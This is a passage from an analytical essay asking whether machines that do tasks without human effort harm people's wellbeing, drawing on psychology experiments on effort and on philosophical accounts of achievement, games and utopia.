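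Now suppose her husband asks a machine to write her a love letter. This saves him an evening's work, far less than the washing machine saves her, but the theory gives more reason to worry about it. He wants her to know how he feels, and part of what would please her is that he sat down and thought about her. The letter will mean less to her if she learns that a machine wrote it. If she never finds out, she may feel closer to him because of something he didn't do, while he knows the words aren't his.

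People can get help with a letter and still express their own feelings, as those who could not write did when they dictated to a scribe. The husband could tell the machine about the week they met, reject drafts that sound nothing like him and keep the one clumsy sentence he wrote himself. If he would otherwise never have written to her, even a letter he barely worked on might bring them closer than silence. Under the theory, then, the effect of using a machine for the laundry or the letter depends on what the task did for people's needs, not on how much effort the machine saves.

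### Satisfying the needs in other ways

The most serious objection to using the theory to defend effort is that, in the self-concordance model, effort helps people only by bringing them closer to their goals and giving them experiences that satisfy their needs. If they can get the same experiences elsewhere, the theory gives no reason to think they are worse off when a machine does a task for them. Working towards a goal also need not feel hard. Sezer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find self-concordant goals less strenuous to pursue than others.

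Competence is plausibly hard to get without effort, because people don't feel effective at something that could not have gone wrong. This would mean that people need some challenges, but not that they need any particular one. The machine's user might get all the challenge he needs from learning the cello while the machine builds his boat, does his laundry and fills in his tax return.

The retired carpenter may have a harder time replacing boat building, because it met all three needs at once. He could join a choir or teach woodwork, but he would have to arrange that himself, in a winter when nothing requires him to leave the house.

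## Does effort itself add value?

In the self-concordance model, effort is only a means to other things. Other research suggests that effort can make a result worth more to the person who worked for it, or be rewarding in itself. If so, the builder gets something from her boat that the machine's user cannot get from his, even if the two boats are identical.

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) defines effort as how intensely a person works, mentally or physically, towards a goal. Effort differs from difficulty, which is a property of the task, so someone can fail an easy algebra problem by not trying. People and other animals usually avoid effort, a tendency psychologists call the law of least work. Rats learn to avoid the more tiring arm of a maze when both arms offer the same reward, and people often accept a smaller reward to get out of hard work. The paradox is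 that some people also climb mountains because it is hard, and people often value a thing more if they had to work for it.

### Joining a dull group

People who go to great trouble to join a club tend to think highly of it. The trouble may make them value the club more, or perhaps only the keenest people put up with it. To separate these possibilities, Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, randomly varied how hard it was for 63 college women to join discussions about the psychology of sex. A third joined straight away. The others first took an "embarrassment test", reading aloud to the male experimenter. The mild version had five words related to sex, such as "virgin", while the severe version had 12 obscene words and two vivid sexual passages from novels.

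Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group talking. It was a recording, which the psychologists had made as boring as they could. The speakers mumbled about the sexual behaviour of animals, contradicted each other and left sentences unfinished. Afterwards the women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Their total ratings averaged 195.3 after the severe test, 171.1 after the mild test and 166.7 after no test. The severe test raised ratings by about 1 SD compared with no test, or an average of 1.7 points per scale. The mild test made no detectable difference compared with no test.

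Aronson and Mills explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash and change one of them to relieve the discomfort. A woman who had just read obscene passages to a stranger would find it easier to decide that the group was interesting than to tell herself that the reading hadn't bothered her. Psychologists call this effort justification, although the women had endured embarrassment rather than hard work.

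Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, found the effect again in an experiment redesigned to rule out other explanations. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do*, repeated the original experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward just for completing the initiation. The effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people got the reward. Dissonance theory predicts such a difference, because the reward gives people a reason for what they went through, so they don't need to find the group interesting.

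### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, tested whether people value things more when they have made them. They chose products that left no room for personal taste, such as a plain black storage box from IKEA. Some students assembled the box and others inspected one that was already assembled. Then all of them said how much they would pay for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. This gives people a reason to bid what the box is worth to them, since a lower bid could lose them a bargain and a higher one could make them overpay.

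The table shows the average bids in all four experiments. In the Lego experiment, students worked in pairs and bid against each other for both sets.

| Product | Bid | Comparison bid |
|---|---|---|
| IKEA box, self-assembled | $0.78 | $0.48, by students given an assembled box |
| Origami, self-folded | $0.23 | $0.05, by other people for the same origami |
| Lego set, self-built | $0.84 | $0.42, for the partner's set |
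| Lego set, self-built and then taken apart | $0.43 | $0.29*, for the partner's set |
| Lego set, already built | $0.32 | $0.26*, for the partner's set |
| IKEA box, self-assembled (second experiment) | $1.46 | $0.59, by students stopped two steps before the end |

*Difference not statistically significant.

The students who assembled the first box bid 63% more for it than those who got it ready-made. They also liked it more, rating it 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint, while the other students rated it 2.50.

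The origami results are more relevant to machines. Other people would pay 27 cents for cranes and frogs folded by experts, so the amateurs valued their own crumpled attempts almost as highly as strangers valued good ones. In a follow-up, 14 students guessed that others would bid about as much for their cranes as they themselves had bid. The builder may therefore be as pleased with her slightly lopsided boat as the machine's user is with his perfect one. But if machines made boats far better than people could build at home, the difference in quality might outweigh the extra value people place on their own work.

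The extra value mostly disappeared when students took their work apart or had to leave it unfinished. Norton and colleagues concluded that labour makes people value its product more only if it ends in success. The unfinished box is weaker evidence for this than the dismantled Lego, because a box that still needs two steps is worth a little less to anyone. Students who had completed the same kind of box also bid quite different amounts, $0.78 in one experiment and $1.46 in another, which had only 39 participants. In that second experiment, finishing added as much value for people who did not see themselves as do-it-yourself types as for those who did, but with so few people a difference could easily have gone undetected.

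According to Inzlicht and colleagues, people also value money they have worked for more than a windfall of the same size, save more of it and share less of it. But people do not always spend real windfalls quickly. The Swedish lottery winners kept much of their money for a decade, and the German recipients saved over a third of theirs. Sharing more of a windfall may be good for the people who receive it and for their friends.

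### Fifteen minutes of walking or waiting

Effort might also make people feel better while they are making it. Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010) argued in *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* that people dread idleness but will not choose to be busy without a reason. According to the website Big Think, nearly a hundred college students filled in surveys fifteen minutes apart. They spent the time between surveys either walking some distance to hand in the first one or waiting with nothing to do.

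Some students could choose whether to walk or wait. Florida Tech's *A Busy Bee is a Happy Bee* explains that they tended to wait, but more of them walked when the researchers offered them sweets for it. The other students had no choice, and the researchers sent half of them on the walk. In both groups, the walkers were happier afterwards than those who had waited. The result for the students without a choice is more convincing because it cannot be due to cheerful people volunteering to walk.

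On the basis of this result, Hsee and his colleagues suggested that people might let mice into their homes to keep idle housekeepers occupied, and that governments might have idle citizens build useless bridges, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The experiment does not support schemes like these. The walk gave students exercise, fresh air and a change of scene, any of which could have lifted their mood without the effort mattering. The students who stayed behind were also not enjoying their leisure, because they had nothing to do, whereas the machine's user can go fishing. The World Database of Happiness excludes the study from its findings on the grounds that it did not use a valid measure of happiness.

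### Animals that work for free food

Many animal species will work for food even when identical food is freely available, a behaviour researchers call contrafreeloading. The law of least work predicts the opposite, and the animals presumably have no moral beliefs about work that could explain the behaviour. Animals also seem to value food more after working for it. Inzlicht and colleagues cite experiments in which rats valued a food more after hard work than after light work, judging by how they pressed levers and licked. Other researchers have found similar effects in pigeons, starlings and locusts.

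Cognitive dissonance is an unlikely explanation in animals, since it requires them to justify their past actions to themselves. Researchers who study animals suggest that effort puts an animal in a worse state, so the same food brings more relief. A starling that has flown back and forth for a seed is hungrier and more tired than one that has not, so the seed does it more good. People may experience the same contrast when they eat lunch after a morning of sawing.

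This explains why an animal would value the food more afterwards, but not why it would choose to work when it could eat for free. It may have learned that work usually pays off, or it may be bored. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people sometimes choose a harder task because the easier one is dull. Someone might work to escape boredom without valuing the effort itself, and would be just as happy with a more interesting easy task.

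### What each explanation predicts about machines

People often value the results of their own work more highly, but the explanations for this imply different outcomes when a machine does the work instead.

| Explanation | Why people value the result or the work | If a machine does everything | If a machine does only the hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | They justify their trouble by liking the result | No extra value, since there is nothing to justify | Less extra value |
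| Competence | Success makes them feel effective | No extra value | Extra value, especially if they would otherwise have failed |
| Contrast | A reward feels better after hard work | No extra value, unless they are tired from something else | Less extra value |
| Learned association | Effort has brought them rewards before, so it becomes pleasant | They may become less willing to make an effort elsewhere | Depends on how much effort remains |
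| Ownership | They value what belongs to them | The same extra value as if they had done it themselves | The same extra value |

Ownership does not seem to explain much of the effect. Students assigned a ready-built Lego set bid only 6 cents more for it than for their partner's. Students who built a set and then took it apart bid less than those who only built one, even though they had handled theirs for longer. This suggests that owning and handling a set are not enough to produce the effect.

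Competence fits these results better than dissonance does. Building a set and then dismantling it takes more effort than only building it, so people would have more effort to justify and dissonance should make them value the set more. Mochon, Norton and Ariely, in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, also attribute the effect to feelings of competence. These feelings may also help explain the 1959 experiment, because the women who read the obscene passages were told they had passed, which might have made them proud of getting in.

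The learned association would matter most for people's lives as a whole. In one experiment, five rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for a reward, while another five had to do it only once. The first group later worked harder at pressing a lever, a task they had not done before. Students and children rewarded for demanding tasks also persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones. *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) reports that people can learn to seek out mental effort for its own sake.

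If rewards for effort make people more willing to work, a machine that supplies rewards without effort might make them less willing. The experiments with students and children compared rewards for hard tasks with rewards for easy ones, so they do not show whether rewarding hard tasks increased persistence, rewarding easy ones reduced it, or both. If easy rewards reduce persistence, someone who grew up with a machine that supplied everything might find it hard to take up the cello. People who have been rewarded for hard work for decades, like the retired carpenter, would probably lose less of their persistence.

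### Mental effort usually feels bad

The benefits of effort would have to outweigh how unpleasant it is. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined results from studies in 2019 and 2020, in which 4,670 people carried out 358 tasks, ranging from categorising sounds to flying simulated fighter missions and operating on patients. After each task, people rated from 0 to 100 how hard they had worked and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt. Tasks that demanded more effort were more unpleasant, and each extra point of average effort was associated with 0.85 more points of bad feeling. A task rated 70 for effort would therefore be about 17 points more unpleasant than one rated 50.

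The three psychologists tested whether the link between effort and bad feeling depended on any of 15 features of the tasks and the people, including education, work experience, feedback, freedom to decide how to do the task and whether the work mattered to others. Only region made a significant difference. The link was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America, but still clear.

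David and colleagues explain the popularity of chess by saying that millions of people enjoy it in spite of the effort, because of its other rewards. However, they measured only bad feelings during the task, and someone who is irritated during a game may be delighted to win it. People also tend to find a task harder and more frustrating when they are doing badly, and the analysis did not adjust for performance. Because each task contributed one average score, the results also cannot rule out that a minority of people enjoy effort.

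Some people do report seeking out and enjoying hard thinking, a tendency psychologists measure as "need for cognition". But in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the easy task when repeatedly offered a choice between an easy and a difficult one. A minority sometimes chose the difficult task, especially for a larger reward. How often they did so depended on how much it slowed them down, so it may not have taken some of them much effort.

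*Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025), a later restatement, proposes three ways to resolve the conflict. People may credit effort with good feelings that really come from its results. They may seek effort only when it brings the largest reward, as the law of least work allows. Or both attitudes may be useful, because disliking effort keeps people from exhausting themselves and being drawn to it keeps them from doing too little. Only the last makes effort valuable for its own sake. If either of the first two is right, a machine that delivered the same results would take nothing away from people, although it might also have to supply the feeling of success.

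### Is the extra value worth the effort?

Inzlicht and colleagues set out the trade-off in a model of how hard people choose to work. For a task with only one possible reward, it comes to:

*expected value = chance of success × value of the result + value of the effort*

In the traditional version, effort has only a cost, so its value is negative. There are two ways to add a benefit. Effort may increase the value of the result by a share, *w*, for each unit of effort:

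*value of the result = original value + w × effort × original value*

Or effort may bring a reward of its own, whether or not the person succeeds:

*value of the effort = reward of the effort − cost of the effort*

Suppose a boat is worth 10 to its builder and takes 5 units of effort, each of which reduces her net gain by 1. The table shows the expected value of trying to build it with no added benefit, with *w* at 0.1, and with a reward of 4 from the effort itself.

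| Chance of finishing | No added benefit | Effort makes the boat worth more | Effort is rewarding in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0% | −5 | −5 | −1 |

The machine's boat is worth 10 and takes no effort, so with these invented numbers, building a boat is never better than being given one. If *w* were 0.2, a builder who was certain to finish would get 15 and do better than her neighbour. The experiments show that *w* is sometimes above zero, but that doesn't settle whether people are better off doing the work.

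The students who assembled the IKEA box valued it at 30 cents more than the others did, but few people would assemble furniture for 30 cents. They bid after the work was done, so they had no reason to subtract the time and effort it had taken. Norton and colleagues did not ask whether the students would rather have skipped the work.

If effort makes the boat itself worth more, the machine's user permanently misses that benefit, but if effort is rewarding in itself, he can have the boat and get that reward by working at the cello. Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence that effort adds value to its product than that it is rewarding in itself.

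### Effort that seems pointless

People often get little from effort they have no reason to make. Besides the dismantled Lego, Norton and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were discouraged from continuing when they watched someone else undo their work. Inzlicht and colleagues add that a large enough reward stops people from valuing a task more because it is difficult, and that too much effort makes a goal less attractive.

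An easy alternative can also make hard work less appealing. People give more to a cancer charity when its fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic, which psychologists call the martyrdom effect. But they are less likely to join the demanding event if there is an obvious and effortless way to raise money for the same cause. If this applied to boats, the machine could harm the builder even if she never used it, because her winter in the shed might seem pointless once she could have a boat by Thursday. That would support the strong form of the claim even for people who go on doing things themselves. But it need not happen, since mountaineers still climb peaks they could reach by helicopter. Someone with a process goal wants to do the climbing, and a helicopter can't meet that goal.

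An experiment with AI gives weak evidence in the same direction. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge three slogans for a campaign about drinking more water. The researchers showed everyone the same slogans but told some people that a professional had written them and others that an AI system had. People who believed the AI had written them found the task less meaningful, by 0.07 SD, and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, against an average of about 26%. They also rated the slogans as worse, which should have given them more reason to suggest a better one. The fall in contributions came mainly from the Dutch participants, and the researchers mention an earlier study in which an AI label made people work harder at a later task.

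Other people's habits may matter less than one would expect. *Inside the Mind* (Lewis, 2026), a round-up of new research, includes 12 studies by Emily Zohar and Michael Inzlicht with 1,957 participants. Norms of high effort led people to work harder, but norms of low effort did not lead them to work less hard. If this holds outside the laboratory, the builder would not work less just because her neighbours had stopped making things.

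### Effort over a lifetime

Nearly all these experiments measured what people thought of a box, a group or a task within about an hour of working on it. Even the effect of past effort on later choices has had little study. Bogdanov et al. (2026) note plenty of evidence that people stick with a plan because they have already spent money on it, but surprisingly few tests of whether mental effort has the same effect.

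Inzlicht's group has since looked at people's lives more broadly. In *Why a work challenge is a good thing*, an article for managers, Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht report that people find more meaning in more challenging tasks, up to a point. *Meaningfulness of Effort* (2025) describes five studies of how much people differ in finding effort meaningful, with 3,323 participants including students and military veterans. People who tended to find effort meaningful were more satisfied with their lives and jobs, found more meaning in life, and had less distress and burnout. The tendency also predicted these outcomes over longer periods.

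This is the closest the research comes to showing that effort is good for people in the long run, but it compares different kinds of people, not lives with more and less effort. The researchers treat the tendency as part of conscientiousness, and conscientious people may do better for many other reasons, such as keeping their promises and paying their bills on time. People may also find effort more meaningful because their past efforts have usually succeeded.

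People may value effort less when someone else benefits from it. In a 2026 study, *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, working for a reward made people value it more when they kept it, but not when it went to another person. The recipients were not friends or family, and the researchers suggest the result might be different if they were. Until someone tests that, we can't infer much from the study about what the carpenter's friends got out of carrying his planks.

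## Is achievement good for the person who achieves?

Experiments on effort measure how much people value what they worked for, or how they feel afterwards. Many philosophers think achievement also benefits people in a way they might not notice.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they wanted, is the best-known argument that wellbeing depends on more than feelings. In his 1974 version people plug in for two years at a time, and in his 1989 version they plug in for life. The machine works perfectly, its users forget that they have plugged in, and nobody has to stay outside to look after others, because everyone can plug in. The only remaining question is whether a life inside would be as good for the person living it. If only feelings mattered, it would be better than almost any real life.

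Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year students given the 1974 case preferred reality. This doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for people. Most people also want to be rich, but that doesn't mean those who don't are making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and perhaps the best explanation is that contact with it is good for them in itself.

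A rival explanation is that people prefer whatever life they already have. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the case by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine and can leave. Felipe De Brigard tested such cases in 2010. In his most quoted result, only 3 of 24 people chose reality, but he had told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, which gave them a good reason to stay apart from habit. Another version is more informative because it said only that real life would be very different. According to Weijers, 59% of the participants in that version stayed in the machine, and 71% did in a similar test on a more varied group. De Brigard adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that risk aversion may also put people off Nozick's offer.

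Weijers tried to remove people's bias towards their present lives by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine. This time 55% thought he should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter. He also found that about a third of those who refused the machine in Nozick's scenario had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

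Other philosophers have replaced the choice with a comparison between two lives, so nobody has to leave a familiar one. Roger Crisp described two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, and in the other a machine supplies the experience of doing so. Most people seem to think the real life is better. However, the real novelist also gives readers a novel, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people may be admiring what the novelist does for others, which is separate from how well the novelist's own life goes.

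Nozick's case is a poor guide to the value of achievement because it takes away real friends, true beliefs and achievement all at once. We can't tell from a refusal to plug in which of these people would miss. The man who gets his boat from a machine still has real friends and knows where the boat came from. For a closer comparison, suppose two women each spend a winter building a boat. One succeeds. The other makes so many mistakes that her brother secretly has a machine redo her work every night. Both boats are sound, and the women are equally proud of their boats for the rest of their lives. If someone thinks the first woman's life went better, the reason can't be her feelings or her boat. It might be her achievement, but it might also be that the brother deceived the second woman.

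### Bradford's account of achievement

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) is the fullest account of what the first woman has and the second lacks. As Bradford (2016) summarises it in *Featured Philosop-her*, an achievement has a difficult process and a product that the person brings about competently.

If achievements did not have to be difficult, almost any successful act would be one. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, but not for most people. Learning to drive is an achievement, but driving to work afterwards is not. Someone who climbs to the summit of Mount Everest has achieved something that a person taken there by helicopter has not.

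The competence requirement rules out pure luck. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), a lottery winner does not win through skill, even though she acted by buying a ticket and nearly everyone who tries to win fails. Bradford does not require that the same process would usually succeed, because the winner of a close race has achieved something even if she would lose a rerun. The line between luck and achievement can be hard to draw. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement that involved luck, while Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, calls Alexander Fleming's discovery of the mould's powers a windfall, because he made it by failing to protect his bacterial cultures from contamination. Both may be right, since turning the discovery into a medicine took other scientists years of skilled work.

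The product of an achievement can be worthless. Standing on top of a mountain or on the far side of a finishing line has no great value. If an achievement were only as valuable as its product, taking a helicopter up Everest would be better than climbing it.

Bradford thinks the process of achieving something is what makes it valuable, and explains this with a theory called perfectionism. According to perfectionists, people flourish by developing and using the capacities characteristic of human beings, such as reason. Bradford adds the will, which people use whenever they make an effort. Doing a difficult task competently therefore takes both will and reason. She also thinks that using both in a single process is worth more than using each separately, so solving an easy puzzle and then carrying heavy shopping upstairs would be worth less than doing one task that required both.

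Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018) describes Bradford's main example, in which Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, and finds every page agonising. Bradford judges that Jones has achieved more. Her argument is that the only difference is how hard the novels were to write, so the difficulty must add the value.

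Her account is egalitarian because anyone who tries hard enough can achieve something great. An amputee who runs a mile may achieve as much as the winner of the Boston Marathon, and the beginner with the leaky boat may achieve more than the master with the sound one.

### Difficulty, skill or sacrifice

Hirji argues that Bradford gives difficulty too much weight. She adapts Virginia Woolf's story of two equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes masterpieces. Judith has to do the housework and marry against her will, and she writes middling sonnets in her few spare moments. If Judith has the harder time, then on Bradford's account her achievement has more essential value than William's, and more than it would have had if her life had been easier and her poems better. Hirji finds this hard to accept, because Judith's tragedy is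 that her life kept her from becoming the poet she could have been.

Bradford can reply that William's poems are worth more to readers, and that Judith showed remarkable determination. Hirji grants the determination, but William struggles with the poems themselves, while Judith mostly struggles to find an hour to write. The difficulty of writing poems helps a poet use her talent, while outside obstacles get in the way of it. So a machine that did Judith's housework would affect her very differently from one that wrote her sonnets.

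Hirji also denies that achievements have to be difficult. After months of practice, a virtuoso may play a very difficult violin piece without strain and be proud of how easy it felt. Bradford answers that becoming a virtuoso was the achievement, and that the performance counts as one only by the standards of other violinists. Hirji replies that a virtuoso who injured his wrist just before the concert would have achieved less than if he had played. A review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a harder case, a poet who writes wonderful short poems in bursts of inspiration, with hardly any practice and no years of effort behind them.

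von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, defends the importance of effort by separating achievement from ability. When people admire effortless success, he argues, they are admiring the talent that it reveals. This explains why students envy a friend who does well without working. It is less convincing for the violinist, whose ease is something he worked for.

Bradford and Hirji ask what makes an achievement valuable. Simon Keller argued in 2004 that achieving a goal is always good in one respect for the person who achieves it, even if the goal is foolish. Portmore explains that, on this kind of view, having a goal means intending to bring something about through one's own efforts. A man who starts a company to get rich, fails, and then inherits millions from an uncle has what he wanted but has not achieved his goal. Keller adds that achieving a goal does a person more good the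 more productive effort they put into it. On this view, the machine's user gains a tiny amount from the effort of making his request, and the builder gains much more.

Portmore thinks sacrifice matters, not effort. He imagines people who all want the same thing equally badly and believe that pressing a button on a television remote will bring it about. Abe has to press it once, Bert for an hour a day for a year, and Carl for just as long on a button twice as stiff. Success seems to matter more for Bert than for Abe, and a little more for Carl than for Bert. Difficulty can't explain this, because a child could easily do what Carl does. Portmore explains it by saying that Bert and Carl have given something up, and success redeems their sacrifice by making it worthwhile.

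These accounts disagree about what would happen to Judith if a machine took over her housework.

| Account | What makes an achievement greater | Judith's achievement as a poet if a machine did her housework |
|---|---|---|
| Bradford | Effort against any kind of difficulty | Smaller, unless she worked harder on the poems |
| Hirji | Fuller use of a human capacity | Greater, because she could develop her talent |
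| Keller | More productive effort towards the goal | Greater, if she spent the extra time writing |
| Portmore | More sacrifice for the goal | Smaller, if she had to give up less in order to write |

Portmore's account gives the least reason to worry about getting things without effort. A sacrifice is a loss to the person who makes it, and redeeming it may only make up for that loss. The machine's user gave nothing up, so he has nothing to redeem. The account would be a reason to worry only if a redeemed sacrifice left people better off than no sacrifice at all, and Portmore's button cases don't show that it does.

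### Testing the argument

Philosophers who value achievement can argue against effortless provision as follows:

1. Achievement is good in itself for the person who achieves.
2. People achieve something only by overcoming difficulty through their own competence.
3. When a machine supplies something without effort on a person's part, it removes that difficulty.
4. So effortless provision removes something that is good for people.

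Hedonists reject the first premise. They think achievements benefit people only through the pleasure they bring and whatever use comes of them. They can explain why so many people disagree by pointing out that achievements usually do bring pleasure and useful things, so people learn to value them and still do when they imagine a case without those effects. Andre Agassi's experience supports the hedonist view. He felt empty when he became the best tennis player in the world, and it is hard to be confident that reaching the top did him any good. Someone who accepts the first premise has to say that it did, in one respect, although he got no joy from it.

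An achievement can also be valuable without being good for the person who achieves it. Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, notes that Bradford treats achievements as valuable whether or not they make the achiever better off. A composer who ruins her health to finish a symphony may have achieved something magnificent that was bad for her. So someone could accept Bradford's account and still reject the first premise, that achievement is good for the achiever. Keller accepts that premise, but he does not think achievement has to be difficult. The argument's two premises therefore come from different kinds of theory.

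Weakening the second premise can repair the argument. Bradford, Hirji and Keller all think people achieve something only through their own activity, whether what counts is difficulty, skill or effort. If a machine does everything, the person faces no difficulty and uses no skill or effort. The dispute about difficulty matters when a machine does part of a task, but not when it does all of it.

Another objection uses the example of a cure for cancer. Suppose a machine could find one this year, while human researchers working alone would need ten more years. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so even a day's delay would mean thousands more deaths. Nobody would hold the machine back so that a person could have the achievement. If achievement is so good for people, it is hard to explain why it counts for nothing here.

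It may count for much less than the patients' lives. People would also abandon a conversation with a friend to rescue a drowning child, and friendship is still good for them. Bradford accepts that other things often matter more than difficulty. Her example is washing clothes with a washboard, which is hard enough to be an achievement, though people usually have more worthwhile things to do. The researchers who would have found the cure do lose something when the machine finds it first, but we would think badly of any who wished it hadn't.

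To find out whether achievement has value of its own, we need cases where little else is at stake, such as hobbies. Hardly anyone who starts a crossword wants to be told the answers. Bradford points out that people choose to bake bread and brew beer in their free time, even though they could easily buy better. This suggests that many people want to do some difficult things for their own sake. A hedonist will say that they do them for fun, and these examples don't rule that out.

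### The achievement gap

The third premise looks obvious for someone who loses a job to a machine. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that it also applies to many who keep theirs. They list four things that affect how great an achievement is: the value of what the person produces, how far it results from the person's own actions rather than luck, how much effort, time or stress the person commits to it, and whether it is voluntary. They think automation tends to reduce the first three.

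A mechanic who used to make car parts may now repair the robots that make them. Danaher and Nyholm compare such workers to a touring musician's road crew, who are needed for the concert but do not play the music. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may walk just as far as before, but no longer has to work out where to go. People who design something and let a machine build it keep more of the achievement, but Danaher and Nyholm expect only a minority to get such jobs. Even designers may lose some credit. The programmers of the Go program AlphaGo, for example, did not work out its winning moves themselves.

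Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that this argument could support either the conclusion that gaps may appear where people used to achieve things or the conclusion that people may end up with fewer opportunities for achievement on balance. The examples of the mechanic and the warehouse worker support only the first. Establishing the second would require counting any new opportunities that appear elsewhere, including those that people create for themselves.

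### Games and utopia

The main reply to the third premise is that people can choose to do difficult things. A machine that can supply a boat removes the need to build one, but people can still build their own.

Bernard Suits worked out this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue about Aesop's idle insect. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

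- The player aims at a result that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball in a hole.
- The player may use only certain means, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole.
- The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

Suits's Grasshopper then imagines a utopia in which machines supply whatever people want as soon as they think of it, and scientists have nothing left to discover. A man who gets bored there takes up carpentry and builds a house, although he could have one instantly. Another tries to solve a scientific problem and refuses to look up the answer. The Grasshopper says that both are playing games, which is what remains worth doing when nobody has to do anything.

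Building the boat by hand over the winter would also become a game in Suits's sense once the builder could order one from the machine. Her goal is a boat, her rule is that she must make it herself, and she accepts the rule because she wants to build. If she built by hand only because she thought hand-built boats were safer, the building would be work.

In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas disagree about why games are good. Hurka finds two sources of value in Suits's definition of a game. The goal and the rules make success difficult, so a player who succeeds has achieved something. The player also chooses the game because it is difficult, and Hurka thinks it is good to love a good thing for the feature that makes it good. On his view, the result of a game is trivial and all the value is in the process. Tasioulas replies that the main good in a game is play itself,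 not achievement.

The disagreement affects what people would need in Suits's utopia. If Hurka is right, an easy game would give them little, so they would have to practise and risk losing. If Tasioulas is right, a cheerful game of snap might do as well. Hurka argued in the New Statesman (2019) that breaking par at golf is difficult by absolute standards, and that fun alone doesn't explain why people admire those who excel at a game or spend years learning to play it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks much of the value of playing games comes from the beauty players experience in their own actions, such as an elegant move. Hurka (2022) agrees that players have these experiences, but doubts that they contribute as much value as achievement does.

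John Danaher developed Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argued that people should welcome the end of paid work, because many jobs are bad for those who do them, but he worried that machines would also cut the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. He considered whether people should merge with technology to keep up with machines, or leave the important problems to machines and look for achievement in games, crafts and other pursuits that need not change anything outside them. He preferred the second.

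Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme world, in which technology makes much of leisure unnecessary as well. Someone who runs to stay healthy would have no reason to go out in the rain if a pill had the same effect, and nobody would need to study a language if they could acquire the knowledge directly. One possible source of purpose he discusses is a process goal, such as running up a particular hill without drugs.

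### Obstacles that don't matter

Critics of Suits's utopia can object that an obstacle people set themselves matters less than a real one. A surgeon who masters a hard operation saves lives. If machines did all the surgery, she could become just as skilled by practising on a realistic model, but she would save nobody. Suits recognised the problem, and at the end of his book the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia who decide that life is hardly worth living if it is only a game. They start to tell themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved problems still need solving.

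The theories of achievement partly support the objection. Hurka thinks a good goal makes an achievement better, and Danaher and Nyholm think a valuable output does. On these views, a surgeon who saves lives achieves more than an equally skilled one who practises on a model. Danaher and Nyholm also say that people cannot earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way to do something can be an achievement.

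But not all unnecessary obstacles are arbitrary. Golfers use clubs because clubs make a rich skill possible, while few people would want to play golf hopping. Danaher and Nyholm themselves count the Go player Lee Sedol's world titles as praiseworthy achievements, although they think his victories were neither good nor bad for the world. So the objection shows at most that some achievements are lesser than others. A life spent on games would still contain achievement, but it would lack whatever benefit comes from being needed.

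Some tasks would also still need human effort in a world of capable machines, because other people care who does them. A daughter may want her father to teach her to sail, however good the machine's lessons are, which gives him a reason to do it beyond the challenge. Bostrom includes purposes that depend on other people's wishes among those that could survive in his utopia. These purposes are limited by how much other people want them. If the daughter came to prefer the machine's lessons, her father would lose his purpose and couldn't restore it by choice.

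Another problem with chosen difficulty is that people can stop choosing it, especially when there is an easy alternative. Suits's definition doesn't address this, but competitions help because other players expect a person to turn up.

There are also achievements that no one can recreate by choice, such as being the first to solve a problem. After a machine has solved it, a person can still work out the answer alone, and may use just as much skill, but will not have discovered anything new. The third premise of the argument is true of these achievements, and of any that depended on other people needing the result.

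### Chess after Deep Blue

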